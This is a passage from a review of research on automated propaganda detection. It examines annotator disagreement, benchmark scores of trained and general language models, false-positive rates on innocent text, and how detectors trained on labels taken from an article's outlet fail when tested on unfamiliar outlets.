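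Their final agreement of 0.63 is not directly comparable with the gamma of 0.30 in the older corpus, because it is an average F1 between pairs of annotators, with credit for partly overlapping spans and no correction for chance. It was also measured on only 20 articles containing 46 spans. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous cases, which should have lowered the figure, but they also trained people until they agreed, which should have raised it.

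### Real articles and made-to-order ones

Readers do much better when they judge whole articles written to be clearly propaganda or clearly not. *When Agents Persuade*, by Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, reports two exercises with the same three readers, two of whom co-wrote the paper.

The first study used 500 real news articles, half of them from outlets classed as propagandistic. One reader labelled all 500, and two others labelled 250 each. Agreement between the first reader and the other two, measured by kappa, was 0.62 and 0.60. After they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the articles, it was 0.87 and 0.84.

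The researchers kept 135 articles as propaganda and 346 as not propaganda, and dropped the remaining 19. Labeling by outlet would have marked all 250 articles from propagandistic outlets as propaganda, but the readers must have judged at least 96 of them not to be propaganda.

In the second exercise, the readers judged 200 articles written by Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. This time kappa was 0.85 and 0.81, without any discussion of the articles. The prompts help explain the higher agreement. For propaganda, the researchers told the model to take an "extreme and uncompromising" position, leave out opposing views and write with passion and urgency. For the neutral articles, they told it to remove emotional language and present all viewpoints evenly. Their software counted about 24 techniques per article in the propaganda and two or three in the neutral articles.

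Real news includes many articles that fall between plain reporting and clear propaganda, such as angry editorials, charity appeals and local papers' campaigns against cuts to school lunches. Readers have to decide where propaganda begins, and two sensible people can draw the line in different places. Almost any line would sort the made-to-order articles the same way.

Practice probably accounts for some of the difference too. Before they saw the model's articles, the readers had already spent a round learning how the others thought, and had reached similar agreement on real news. The study cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the extreme texts. Agreement also varied with the question. When the readers counted six techniques in the same 200 articles, kappa ranged from 0.78 for appeal to fear to 0.30 for doubt.

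### What disagreement does to a score

The same study shows how much a detector's measured errors can depend on who labels the articles. The researchers trained a classifier for whole articles, partly on the real ones they had checked by hand, and it reached an F1 of 0.98 on its test set. They then compared its answers for the 200 model-written articles with each reader's labels. By the first reader's labels, it wrongly flagged 13 of 128 innocent articles, a false positive rate of 10%. By the labels of the other two readers, who had split the same 200 articles between them, it wrongly flagged 3 of 116, or less than 3%.

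Some errors are clear mistakes that few readers would defend as a difference of opinion. The researchers' separate detector for techniques tended to flag insults that a reporter was quoting. It also treated "praying for our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, and it flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language.

Where readers disagree, their disagreement limits the accuracy that a test can measure. Software that exactly copied the first annotator of the Propaganda Techniques Corpus would have that annotator's gamma of 0.58 against the gold labels, even though each of its apparent errors would match a professional's judgement. Software trained on the gold labels could score higher by learning the team's habits, but this would show that it had become better at predicting the team's decisions, not necessarily at recognising manipulation.

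Gold labels can also be plainly wrong, in ways that harm honest writers. The model that Sahitaj and colleagues used found no propaganda span in 94 of the 4,534 tweets that people had labelled as propaganda. The researchers read those 94 and saw a fairly clear technique or propagandistic framing in 30. Most of the rest were news reports, discussions or opinion pieces with no explicit propaganda in them. A detector that correctly found no propaganda in those tweets would have been scored as wrong.

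### Modelling the disagreement

Some researchers think it is a mistake to insist on a single label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where readers systematically differ, a model should learn the spread of their answers as the truth. If six readers in ten consider "hungry" loaded in the sentence about school lunches, the model should output 60%, because a plain "yes" would hide the disagreement.

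There is some evidence that training models on annotators' disagreement helps. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments that leave a step unstated, compares the same kind of model trained on the same texts with either the majority label or the spread of labels. Recall on the implicit arguments, where annotators disagreed most, was 61% with the majority label and 71% with the spread. The training objective also changed, so the paper does not attribute the whole gain to the disagreement.

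The closest work to propaganda detection is *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025). Two experts marked 20 types of fallacy, many of them taken from the propaganda lists, in 1,440 Italian social media posts. They discussed every difference over five rounds and about 380 hours, correcting slips of attention but letting genuine differences of interpretation stand. Agreement on spans ended at a gamma of 0.62. The level they could reach by discussion hardly changed between rounds, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement came from genuine differences of interpretation. The experts agreed most on doubt and slogans and least on cherry picking, which is close to card stacking.

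Ramponi and colleagues then kept both sets of labels. Their trained models produce a separate answer for each expert, and the researchers score every model against both experts and average the results. This is fairer than forcing a compromise, but it is important to separate mistakes from real disagreements first. For the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, the team discussed the marks made by only one annotator and accepted more than half of them, so many of the original disagreements may have been oversights. A model trained on the labels from before that discussion would have learned any such oversights as if they were differences of opinion.

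Software may also be able to predict which passages annotators will disagree on. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tested this on a related task, identifying the human values behind an argument. Their best model predicted disagreement with an average F1 of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. They suggest collecting extra labels for arguments likely to cause disagreement, and a platform could similarly send such passages to a person instead of acting on a flag automatically.

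None of these methods determines which reader is right, and a spread of labels is only as informative as the group that produced it. With two experts, the share who flag a passage can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The columnist can learn from a figure of 50% that one of two people objected to a phrase, but not how the paper's own readers or a wider public would have taken it.

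## Benchmark tests: how well AI finds persuasion techniques

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled texts with an agreed way of scoring answers, which lets researchers compare systems. Trained annotators often disagree about the labels, so a high score means only that a system reproduces one team's decisions.

### The 2020 contest

Most tests on English news are based on the contest that Da San Martino and colleagues ran in 2020. Of the 250 teams that signed up, 44 submitted results on the 90 test articles.

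In the first of the contest's two tasks, a system received a plain article and had to mark the words that used any technique. The winning team, Hitachi, reached an F1 of 0.52, with 57% precision and 47% recall. These scores include partial credit for spans that only roughly matched. The organisers later found a bug in their scoring software, but fixing it barely changed the ranking.

In the second task, systems received spans that people had already marked and had to identify which of 14 techniques each span used. The winner, ApplicaAI, correctly classified 62% of them. Its F1 ranged from 0.77 for loaded language to 0.08 for a merged category of bandwagon appeals and comparisons with Hitler. A tool for newsrooms or platforms would have to do both tasks on an unmarked article, and it could not classify any span it missed in the first.

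The contest also showed that practice scores can overstate how well a system performs. Before the final test, teams could submit answers on 75 other articles as often as they liked and see their scores. The team that led the first task in practice, with an F1 of 0.53, came 25th on the final articles with 0.36, although both sets of articles came from the same websites.

All the leading systems were trained on the contest's labelled articles. General language models that needed only a prompt came later, and at first they did worse. NYU's *Large Language Models fall short in detecting propaganda* describes a 2024 test by Julia Jose and Rachel Greenstadt, who asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to find six techniques in news articles. A trained model built on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, outperformed all three on every technique. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the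 general models were better at finding name calling and loaded language than appeals to fear and flag-waving.

### Whole articles

In October 2026, Creanga and colleagues reported that the best general model had slightly overtaken the best model trained for the task. They gave 17 general models, one of them fine-tuned, the full text of articles from the 2020 corpus and asked which of the 14 techniques appeared anywhere in each article. They also trained two smaller models, and the better one reached an F1 of 0.632.

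The last column of the table is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of techniques a model reported for each one in the gold labels. A figure above 1 means the model flagged more techniques than the annotators did.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reported per gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5, list only | 53.75% | 77.93% | 0.636 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1, list only | 53.60% | 70.67% | 0.610 | 1.3 |
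| GPT-4.1, list with explanations | 36.68% | 94.69% | 0.529 | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on labelled articles | 71.68% | 45.25% | 0.555 | 0.6 |

When asked to explain each choice, GPT-4.1 found nearly everything the annotators had found, but almost two-thirds of what it reported was wrong. This may be partly due to the prompt, which asks for "an explanation to why the technique is present" and so may encourage the model to justify each technique in turn. The effect varied by model. Asking for explanations lowered Gemini Flash 2.5's precision by about three points and raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 by one point. Still, a platform that wants to show writers a reason for every flag should test the exact prompt it plans to use, because scores from a prompt that asks only for a list of techniques may not apply.

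The 0.636 reported by Creanga and colleagues measures something different from the winning 62% from 2020, though they present it as an improvement. In the 2020 contest, people had already found the spans, and a technique that appeared nine times in an article counted nine times. In the newer test, the model had to search the whole article, but each technique counted only once, however often it appeared.

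That makes common techniques very easy to get right. The articles average 875 words, counting punctuation marks as words, and most come from propagandist websites, so nearly all of them probably contain some loaded language. If nine in ten do, a system that answered "loaded language" for every article would have an F1 of 0.95 for that technique, slightly higher than Gemini Flash 2.5's 0.94.

Its scores for other techniques were mostly much lower:

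| Technique | F1, Gemini Flash 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.94 |
| Name calling | 0.82 |
| Flag-waving | 0.69 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.64 |
| Doubt | 0.56 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.33 |
| False dilemma | 0.29 |
| Bandwagon | 0.18 |

The plain average over the 14 techniques is about 0.52. The headline figure of 0.636 is higher because it pools every answer, which gives common techniques more weight.

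The scores may also overstate or understate how well AI can find these techniques. The corpus has been public for years, so the models may have seen the test articles and their labels in training, as Creanga and colleagues acknowledge. That would inflate the scores. But the two prompts did not define the techniques, and the newest models in the study date from 2025. Better prompts and the models in use in December 2026 might well produce higher scores.

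### How often models flag innocent sentences

None of those figures measures how likely an innocent text is to be flagged. *Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using 200 sentences from the same news corpus. Annotators had marked half of them as containing a technique and left the rest unmarked. Each model was given definitions of the techniques and told to act as a neutral annotator. If it named any technique, the sentence counted as propaganda. The researchers ran every test three times and averaged the results.

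| Model | Propaganda sentences flagged | Innocent sentences cleared | Innocent sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 55% | 45% |
| o3 | 96% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 61% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 56% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 97% | 44% | 56% |

All the models missed few of the marked sentences but wrongly flagged a large share of the others. The two models with the highest false positive rates, o3 and QwQ-32B, are designed to reason at length before answering.

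The figures are rough because the test included only 100 innocent sentences. GPT-4.1's true rate of clearing such sentences could plausibly be between 48% and 67%. The innocent sentences also came from a corpus dominated by propagandist websites, so they may be harder to clear than a typical sentence from a news agency. The OpenAI models date from August 2024 and April 2025, and newer ones may wrongly flag fewer innocent sentences. The effect of a 42% false positive rate on a platform would also depend on how much of its content is propaganda.

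The scoring rule makes over-flagging more likely. The prompt defined 17 techniques, which gave the model 17 chances to flag each sentence. Suppose a model wrongly saw each technique in 3% of the sentences that contained none of them, and that these mistakes were independent. It would avoid all 17 mistakes in about 60% of those sentences (0.97^17) and wrongly flag the other 40%. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, but a longer list of techniques will generally produce more false flags unless the model applies each label less readily.

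Consulting several models did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, three OpenAI models labelled each sentence and gave reasons, and then each model saw all the answers and made its own final decision. When GPT-4.1 decided, the share of innocent sentences cleared fell from 58% to 47%. It fell from 55% to 43% with GPT-4o and hardly changed with o3. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weaker models worsened the decisions of the stronger ones.

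### Three kinds of wrong flag

Sharma and colleagues read the explanations that the models gave for their false positives and sorted them by how convincing they were.

| Type | Sentence | Technique the model named | The model's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible | "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" | Doubt | The question implies that something will go wrong |
| Overreaching | "As a firearms expert, he questioned the lack of flashes" from a gunman's supposed windows | Appeal to authority, doubt | The sentence mentions expertise and questions something |
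| Unconvincing | "Completing this poll grants you access to Freedom Outpost updates free of charge" | Loaded language | "Freedom" has positive associations |

The Norwich sentence looks sarcastic, and many readers would agree with the model's label. The firearms sentence appears to fit the definitions, but it reports what somebody asked and why he might know. In the last example, the model labelled the name of a website as rhetoric.

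The researchers give examples of each type of false positive but no count, so their study does not show what share were real mistakes. The sorting also depended on judgement. For example, a model labelled "The unfortunate Dowden suffers from memory loss" as name calling, and the researchers class that label as defensible. A reader could just as well take "unfortunate" as ordinary sympathy and call the label a mistake.

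Models wrongly assigned loaded language to the news sentences more often than any other technique. For the OpenAI models, name calling and doubt came next. The open models also tended to label text as causal oversimplification or exaggeration where the annotators had found no technique.

### People and models together

The same researchers tested whether people and models do better together, using 200 journalists' posts on X rather than news articles. Two people labelled each post, and a third settled the gold label. The dataset kept the annotators' separate labels.

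In the first arrangement, a model read the two people's labels and made the final decision. GPT-4o did best, with an average F1 across both classes of 0.84, and it wrongly flagged 14% of the innocent posts. When it worked alone, its F1 was 0.76 and it wrongly flagged 20%. In the second arrangement, GPT-4.1 replaced one of the two people, and GPT-4o's F1 was 0.79.

The first result probably overstates the benefit of human labels, because the two labels given to GPT-4o were also the starting point for the gold label. QwQ-32B received the same pairs of labels and still flagged 57% of the innocent posts.

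A model made the final decision in both arrangements. On platforms that use human reviewers, software normally chooses what to review and a person decides. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work, or whether reviewers would reject a wrong flag that came with a fluent explanation.

### Finding the exact words

Scores fall further when a system has to mark the words and name the technique as well. Afroz and colleagues tested this on their corpus of Indian news, using the method in which a model revises its reasoning over 25 rounds. Their best prompted model reached an average F1 of 0.364 across 20 techniques, higher than with any of the simpler prompts they tried. A version of the model that they trained on the labels reached 0.412.

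These scores would be lower without partial credit. The annotators' agreement of 0.63 is averaged differently, but it is far enough above the software's scores to suggest that the software had room to improve.

On the older English corpus, the method's best score was only 0.200, compared with 0.235 for the trained model, and some simpler prompts also beat it. Afroz and colleagues think the method did worse on this corpus because the English articles cover many subjects. The Indian articles cover two political disputes, so the worked examples in the prompt usually concerned the same events as the article being judged.

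In one of their examples of errors, the model marked a passage that called an action "unlawful" and "not legally correct", although the annotators had found nothing persuasive in it. This error should worry court reporters, because the passage used strong words factually. In another example, the model missed a speaker's sneer that a promise of citizenship was "just a lollipop and a show-off", which ridicules the policy without using any standard term of abuse.

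### Tests of models released in 2026

Newer models have not closed the gap on this kind of test. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, and GPT-5 on 3,993 English sentences, most of which contained no technique. The researchers gave these general models only instructions and definitions, and compared them with much smaller models they had trained on about 19,000 labelled English sentences.

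| Question about the sentence | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain any technique? | 0.66 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.74 |
| Which of the 23 techniques? | 0.25–0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Which words, and which technique? | 0.18–0.20 | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.26 |

The ranges cover prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the first row, the score is the average of the F1 for sentences with a technique and the F1 for sentences without one. Tossing a coin would give 0.47, so 0.67 is a modest improvement over chance.

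Part of the shortfall may come from the prompt. The large general models had to answer all the questions at once, while the open models got a separate prompt for each. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.68 on the first question when given that question alone, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the combined prompt, its score dropped to about 0.61.

The test also covered Arabic, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on the first question, barely above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Small trained models reached 0.78. The annotators had found techniques in 64% of the Arabic texts and 28% of the English ones. The texts differed, and many of the Arabic ones were posts about a war. Even so, a model can learn from a team's labels how readily that team applies the definitions, which it cannot learn from the definitions alone.

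In *Transformer-Based Detection of Propaganda Techniques in a Low-Resource Language*, Rizgelienė, Zaranka and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Lithuanian, which has far less training text than English. They trained a Lithuanian model on articles annotated for ten techniques, used nine of them, and compared the model with GPT-5.3, another 2026 model. The trained model found spans with an F1 of 0.72. This score can't be compared directly with the 0.52 from the 2020 contest, because the Lithuanian annotators usually marked whole sentences, which are easier to match than single words.

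At naming techniques, the trained model averaged 0.58 when it judged every sentence and 0.61 when the span-finder narrowed the search first. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.54 with definitions only and 0.53 with ten examples added to them. These scores again average the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent". For a rare technique, a system that always answered "absent" would score almost 0.50, only slightly below GPT-5.3. The trained model's lead is less certain than the scores suggest because the researchers trained each version only once, and results can vary from run to run.

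GPT-5.3 scored higher on one technique, comparisons with Hitler or Stalin (0.77 against 0.75). Such comparisons usually mention Nazism or fascism, so a model can find them from a definition alone.

Given only a definition of oversimplification, GPT-5.3 classified 52% of sentences correctly. With ten examples, it classified about 85% correctly, but its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. An accuracy of about 85% with an F1 of 0.46 is possible only if about 15% of the sentences contained oversimplification and the model flagged almost no sentences. With the definition alone, it must therefore have wrongly flagged at least a third of all the sentences. The examples made the model flag far fewer sentences, but it was not much better at telling which ones contained oversimplification.

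Some public tools use this kind of software despite its low scores. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences in an article and names the technique when the user hovers over them. Its trained classifier covers 23 techniques. Across nine languages, its F1 score averaged 0.24 per technique and was 0.42 when all answers were pooled. A slider lets users hide the less confident flags, which is sensible given these scores.

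### Asking a narrower question

One test of a 2026 model gave clearly better results, but it asked about propaganda themes rather than persuasion techniques. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, collected 2,183 documents from search engines in nine languages. For each document, trained people and several models answered one question about a theme of Russian state propaganda, such as whether sanctions on Russia mainly harm the European Union. A document counted as positive if it supported the Russian version.

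GPT-5.4 had a precision of 73%, a recall of 69% and an F1 of 0.71. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the innocent documents. That is far below the 42% for GPT-4.1 on news sentences, but the tests differed in more than the model. GPT-5.4 answered one specific question about a long stretch of text, while GPT-4.1 applied 17 broad definitions to a single sentence.

Smaller models wrongly flagged more of the documents that did not support Russian claims, about 9% for GPT-5-nano and 16% for Qwen2.5-7B. They tended to treat any document about a Russian claim as supporting it. For example, they could flag a news report on Russia's law against "gay propaganda" for discussing the law. But they also caught more of the documents that did support the claims, with recall of 76% and 79%. Every general model in the test scored between 81% and 83% when the share of supporting documents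 it flagged was averaged with the share of other documents it correctly left unflagged. Much of GPT-5.4's advantage therefore came from flagging documents less readily.

In this test, unlike the Lithuanian and English ones, the general models beat the trained models, which had an F1 of about 0.5. There were only 388 supporting documents to train on, and the trained models processed only the opening of each. Training seems to help when there are many labels and the annotators' standard is hard to put into words.

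A platform could label an article correctly by this benchmark's standard and still make a false accusation if it treated the label as proof of propaganda. One document labelled as supporting a Russian narrative was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were backfiring on Europe. Tonneau and colleagues stress that the label does not judge the author's views or the newspaper's editorial line.

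### Model errors and label errors

As language models improve, they should be able to avoid the most obvious mistakes, such as flagging the "Freedom" in a website's name or treating a report about a claim as support for it. These errors occur when models flag a word or topic without accounting for how the sentence uses it. More context would also help. Sharma and colleagues gave their models isolated sentences, without the context needed to tell whether the question about Norwich was the writer's sarcasm or a quotation.

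Reducing over-flagging may not require a better model. In the Lithuanian test, a few examples were enough to swing a model from one extreme to the other. A higher threshold or a stricter instruction can have a similar effect, but the model then misses more propaganda.

Other errors come from the labels, so a more capable model could keep making them. A model loses points if it flags a sarcastic question that the annotators missed, or if it labels a borderline case as other trained readers would but the annotators did not. This would help explain why small trained models beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on English sentences. The small models are much weaker at almost everything else, but they were trained on thousands of the team's labeling decisions.

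In the Lithuanian test, the trained model did worst on vagueness and on the group that includes whataboutism, the same techniques on which the human annotators had agreed least. In the search-engine test, when two annotators disagreed about whether a document supported a narrative, a third decided 62% of the time that it did not. So people, like the small models, were more likely to see support that wasn't there than to miss support that was.

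Rare techniques are a separate problem because models have few examples to learn from. In the English part of Kmainasi and colleagues' test, 11 techniques had fewer than 20 examples each, and the researchers' main trained model scored zero on ten of them. With so few examples, one or two answers can also change a model's score considerably, so the benchmark could hardly show it if a better model did well on these techniques.

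Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by showing new readers the sentences on which a model and the gold label disagree, without saying which answer came from the model. If the readers mostly sided with the gold label, the false positive rates in these tests would be about right. If they split evenly, a large part of the measured error would be disagreement between people. The model would have flagged an innocent writer in either case, but in the second a human moderator might well have flagged the writer too.

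## Transfer tests: whole articles from unfamiliar sources

Some detectors that judge whole articles score above 97%, while systems that look for persuasion techniques have stayed near 60%. The document classifier of Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, for example, reached an F1 of 0.98. Many of the whole-article detectors had an easier task, because most large article collections label articles by outlet, and a model can do well just by identifying the outlet.

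A transfer test checks for this by training a model on some outlets and testing it on others.

### Labels taken from the outlet

Outlet-derived labels usually come from rating sites such as Media Bias/Fact Check. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) calls these labels a coarse approximation that inevitably adds noise. According to *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), most datasets for predicting an article's political leaning were also built by giving each article its outlet's label.

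Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019) released the QProp dataset in *Proppy*. It has 51,294 articles from 104 outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check had classed ten of the outlets as propagandistic, so the dataset labels all 5,737 of their articles as propaganda. Two websites, Freedom Outpost and FrontPage Magazine, supplied half of those articles.

Some of these labels must be wrong. Readers in the study by Jose and her colleagues judged that at least 96 of 250 articles from propagandist outlets were not propaganda. If QProp had the same share, about 2,200 of its propaganda labels would be wrong, and a detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would falsely accuse the writers of those articles. Because of such errors, Da San Martino and colleagues accept outlet-derived labels for training a system but not for testing one. A rating site can also misjudge an entire outlet.

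The labels also let a model take a shortcut by learning an outlet's habits, such as its favourite subjects, spellings and page layout, and perhaps the invitation to subscribe at the end of each article.

### What happens on new outlets

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues tested for this shortcut by giving a simple statistical classifier different descriptions of each article. One was a count of words and short phrases, which mostly reflect the topic. Another was a count of three-character sequences, which capture punctuation, word endings and other traces of style. They first tested the classifier on new articles from the outlets it had trained on. Then they split the outlets into two groups, each with five propagandist ones, trained the classifier on one group and tested it on the other.

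The table also includes their result on an older collection with only two propagandist outlets, and a similar test of RoBERTa from *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021).

| Test | Familiar outlets | Unfamiliar outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Older collection, words and characters (F1) | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| QProp, characters (F1) | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| QProp, words (F1) | 0.76 | 0.45 |
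| Unreliable news, RoBERTa (accuracy) | 97% | 80% |

The two QProp columns are not strictly comparable, because the second test used different articles and left fewer for training. Still, scores fell much more with word counts than with character sequences, which fits the idea that the classifier was using words to identify outlets and their topics.

The classifier did learn something that carried over to unfamiliar outlets. It scored an F1 of 0.64 on the second QProp test, while flagging every article would have scored about 0.20, since only 11% came from propagandist outlets. Variety in the training data also seemed to help. The character method averaged 0.35 on unfamiliar outlets when trained on one propagandist outlet, and it improved with each outlet added, reaching 0.64 with five. Part of that gain may come from having more training articles.

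Zhou and colleagues studied unreliable news rather than propaganda, but their labels also came from Media Bias/Fact Check. To measure how much a model could achieve by memory alone, they shuffled the labels among the outlets at random, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer had anything to do with the quality of the reporting. RoBERTa still classified 95% of the test articles correctly, which it could do only by recognising the outlets. Its score of 97% with the real labels is therefore hardly evidence that it could judge quality, though the shuffled test doesn't prove that it ignored quality when the labels were real.

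RoBERTa's performance on unfamiliar outlets was also unpredictable. It averaged 80% across five ways of dividing the outlets between training and testing, but individual results ranged from below 60% to above 90%. It did better on outlets that resembled those in its training data. Its correct answers were often about sport, and its mistakes were mostly in political news, where platforms would most need accuracy.

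Labeling articles by their outlet can misclassify an honest article. In one of their examples, the *Daily Mail* reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The article was reliable and similar to other outlets' coverage that day, but it counted as unreliable because Media Bias/Fact Check gave the *Daily Mail* a low rating for factual reporting.

### The 99.7% detector

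*Exposing propaganda* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2024) reported even higher scores. The researchers collected 18,729 articles in nine languages from five websites. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, and Viginum, a French state body that watches for foreign interference, had identified all five as propaganda outlets. The sites appeared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. For comparison, the researchers gathered mainstream press articles in English and French that mentioned Russia and Ukraine.

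In English, RoBERTa classified 99.7% of the test articles correctly. A much simpler model that used only word counts reached 98.5%.

The scores made the researchers suspicious, because a model that uses only word frequencies cannot follow an argument. The two groups of articles had to differ in some simpler way. In French, the propaganda sites more often wrote "Kiev" and the mainstream press "Kyiv". The mainstream articles also had more commas and quotation marks, named weekdays more often, and more often used the word *lire* ("read"), which may have come from links to other stories.

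Some of these cues may reflect good journalism, since reporters who say when things happened and quote people will use more names of weekdays and quotation marks, but the spelling of a city's name does not. A model that relies on that spelling could mistake an honest writer who still uses "Kiev" for a propagandist, and a propaganda site could avoid detection by changing it.

Six annotators, some of whom had designed the study, read 95 of the French articles with the web addresses removed. They rarely labeled the mainstream articles "propaganda" and used the label far more often for articles from the propaganda sites. The two groups therefore differed in ways that people could see, but the high scores cannot show whether the models had detected those differences.

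Two years later, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, set harder tests. They divided the English articles into training and test sets in four ways:

- Random: articles from the same outlets appeared in both sets.
- Sources: the test set contained only outlets absent from training.
- Political: the mainstream training articles came from left-leaning outlets and the test articles from right-leaning ones.
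- Credibility: the mainstream training articles came from outlets with high credibility ratings and the test articles from outlets with low ones.

In the political and credibility tests, the propaganda came from the same websites throughout. These tests therefore mainly show how a model treats unfamiliar mainstream outlets, which is useful for studying false accusations.

The researchers compared two small models. The text-only model converted each article into 300 numbers based on its words. The hybrid model also received the article's genre, its topic and counts for 23 persuasion techniques, all supplied by GATE Cloud's public software.

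| Test | Text only: accuracy | Text only: F1 | Hybrid: accuracy | Hybrid: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.45% | 0.885 | 78.08% | 0.875 |
| Sources | 20.54% | 0.000 | 79.45% | 0.884 |
| Political | 79.45% | 0.885 | 69.86% | 0.817 |
| Credibility | 20.54% | 0.000 | 79.45% | 0.870 |

### A detector that flags everything

The text-only model's F1 of zero on two tests means that it found none of the propaganda. A detector could match its other two, higher results by calling every article propaganda. Suppose that 79.45% of the test articles are propaganda. The detector would be right about those articles and wrong about the rest, so its accuracy and precision would both be 79.45%. Its recall would be 100% because it would miss no propaganda.

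F1 = 2 × 0.7945 × 1 ÷ (0.7945 + 1) = 0.885

Those are the text-only model's scores on the random and political tests. Calling every article innocent would be right for the remaining 20.55%, which matches the model's accuracy on the other two tests. The model apparently gave every article in a test the same answer, so it had not learned to tell the two groups apart. It did this even on the random test, where it had trained on the same outlets, so unfamiliar outlets cannot fully explain its zeros.

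The hybrid model never beats this baseline either. Its accuracy matches the baseline's 79.45% on two tests and is lower on the other two, and its F1 is below the baseline's 0.885 on all four.

Readers can also use the published scores to work out how often the hybrid model flagged mainstream articles. Every score is consistent with a test set of 73 articles, 58 of them propaganda and 15 mainstream. The real test sets may have been larger, since a tenth of the English articles would be about 420, but the percentages would be about the same.

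| Test | Propaganda flagged | Mainstream wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 of 58 | 14 of 15 | 93% |
| Sources | 57 of 58 | 14 of 15 | 93% |
| Political | 49 of 58 | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| Credibility | 50 of 58 | 7 of 15 | 47% |

The hybrid model barely distinguished propaganda from ordinary news on three of the four tests, though it was steadier than a text-only model that had collapsed. Faye and colleagues call the hybrid the most robust model they tried because it learned in all four cases and had the highest average F1 (0.861) with the least variation. Labelling every article as propaganda would do better on both F1 measures, with an average of 0.885 and no variation.

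The credibility test is the exception. The hybrid model flagged 86% of the propaganda and 47% of the mainstream articles, so it had learned something useful. The counts of persuasion techniques also had their largest relative influence in this test, which partly supports the researchers' idea that such features help with unfamiliar outlets. But the mainstream articles came from the *Daily Mail* and Fox News, and a platform could hardly use a detector that wrongly flagged nearly half of them.

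The researchers did not report RoBERTa's results on the harder tests, so these findings don't show how far its 99.7% would have fallen. RoBERTa is a much more capable model than either of the two they compared.

In *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020) doubted that F1 scores of around 0.90 meant that propaganda detection was solved. When they trained and tested on the same collection of news articles, their best F1 was 0.93. When they trained on separately labelled sentences and tested on those articles, it was 0.688. Flagging every article would have scored 0.667, because half of them were propaganda. With a precision of 53% and a recall of 96%, the model wrongly flagged about 84% of the ordinary articles. This result probably overstates the difficulty of moving between outlets, because moving from sentences to whole articles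 is a harsher change.

Deliberate rewording can also lower detection, and Wang and colleagues expect propagandists to find new forms that trained classifiers miss.

### When opinion looks like propaganda

A model that doesn't rely on the outlet can still learn the wrong distinction. Faye and colleagues used GATE Cloud's software to sort their articles by genre, and *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact share in each genre.

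| Genre | Propaganda sites | Mainstream press |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 78% | 55% |
| Reporting | 3% | 38% |
| Satire (the remainder) | 19% | 7% |

A crude rule that calls an article propaganda unless it is straight reporting would flag 97% of the propaganda and 62% of the mainstream articles. If these shares held in a test set that was 79.45% propaganda, the rule's F1 would be about 0.91, higher than the hybrid model's on any of the four tests. But because the rule only checks whether an article is straight reporting, it would flag every newspaper column as propaganda and miss any propaganda written as a news report.

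The genre labels are doubtful. It would be odd if more than half of a collection drawn largely from news agencies and major newspapers were opinion. People who labelled the French sample judged close to 90% of the mainstream articles descriptive and almost nothing in the sample satirical. The software may therefore have mistaken much of the reporting for opinion, and those errors would affect any detector that uses its labels.

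The public version of Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues' detector gave each article a propaganda score from 0 to 1 and sorted the day's news into five bins. In the researchers' example, two articles about the 2018 Helsinki meeting between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, from Sky News and HuffPost, scored 0.32 or less. A Fox News opinion column about the aftermath scored 0.95 and went into the top bin. The column may have been propaganda by some definitions, but the scores would look much the same if the detector had flagged the writer's work only because it was an opinion piece.

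Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues deliberately avoided a yes-or-no verdict, because an article might contain only pieces of propaganda. A later site came close to giving one. *Tanbih* (2019) describes the site's classifier, which was trained on the same kind of outlet-derived labels. The site labelled articles scoring 0.8 or more "very likely" to be propagandistic. A reader would naturally take that as a judgement on the article, but the classifier had learned how closely an article resembled those from the listed outlets.

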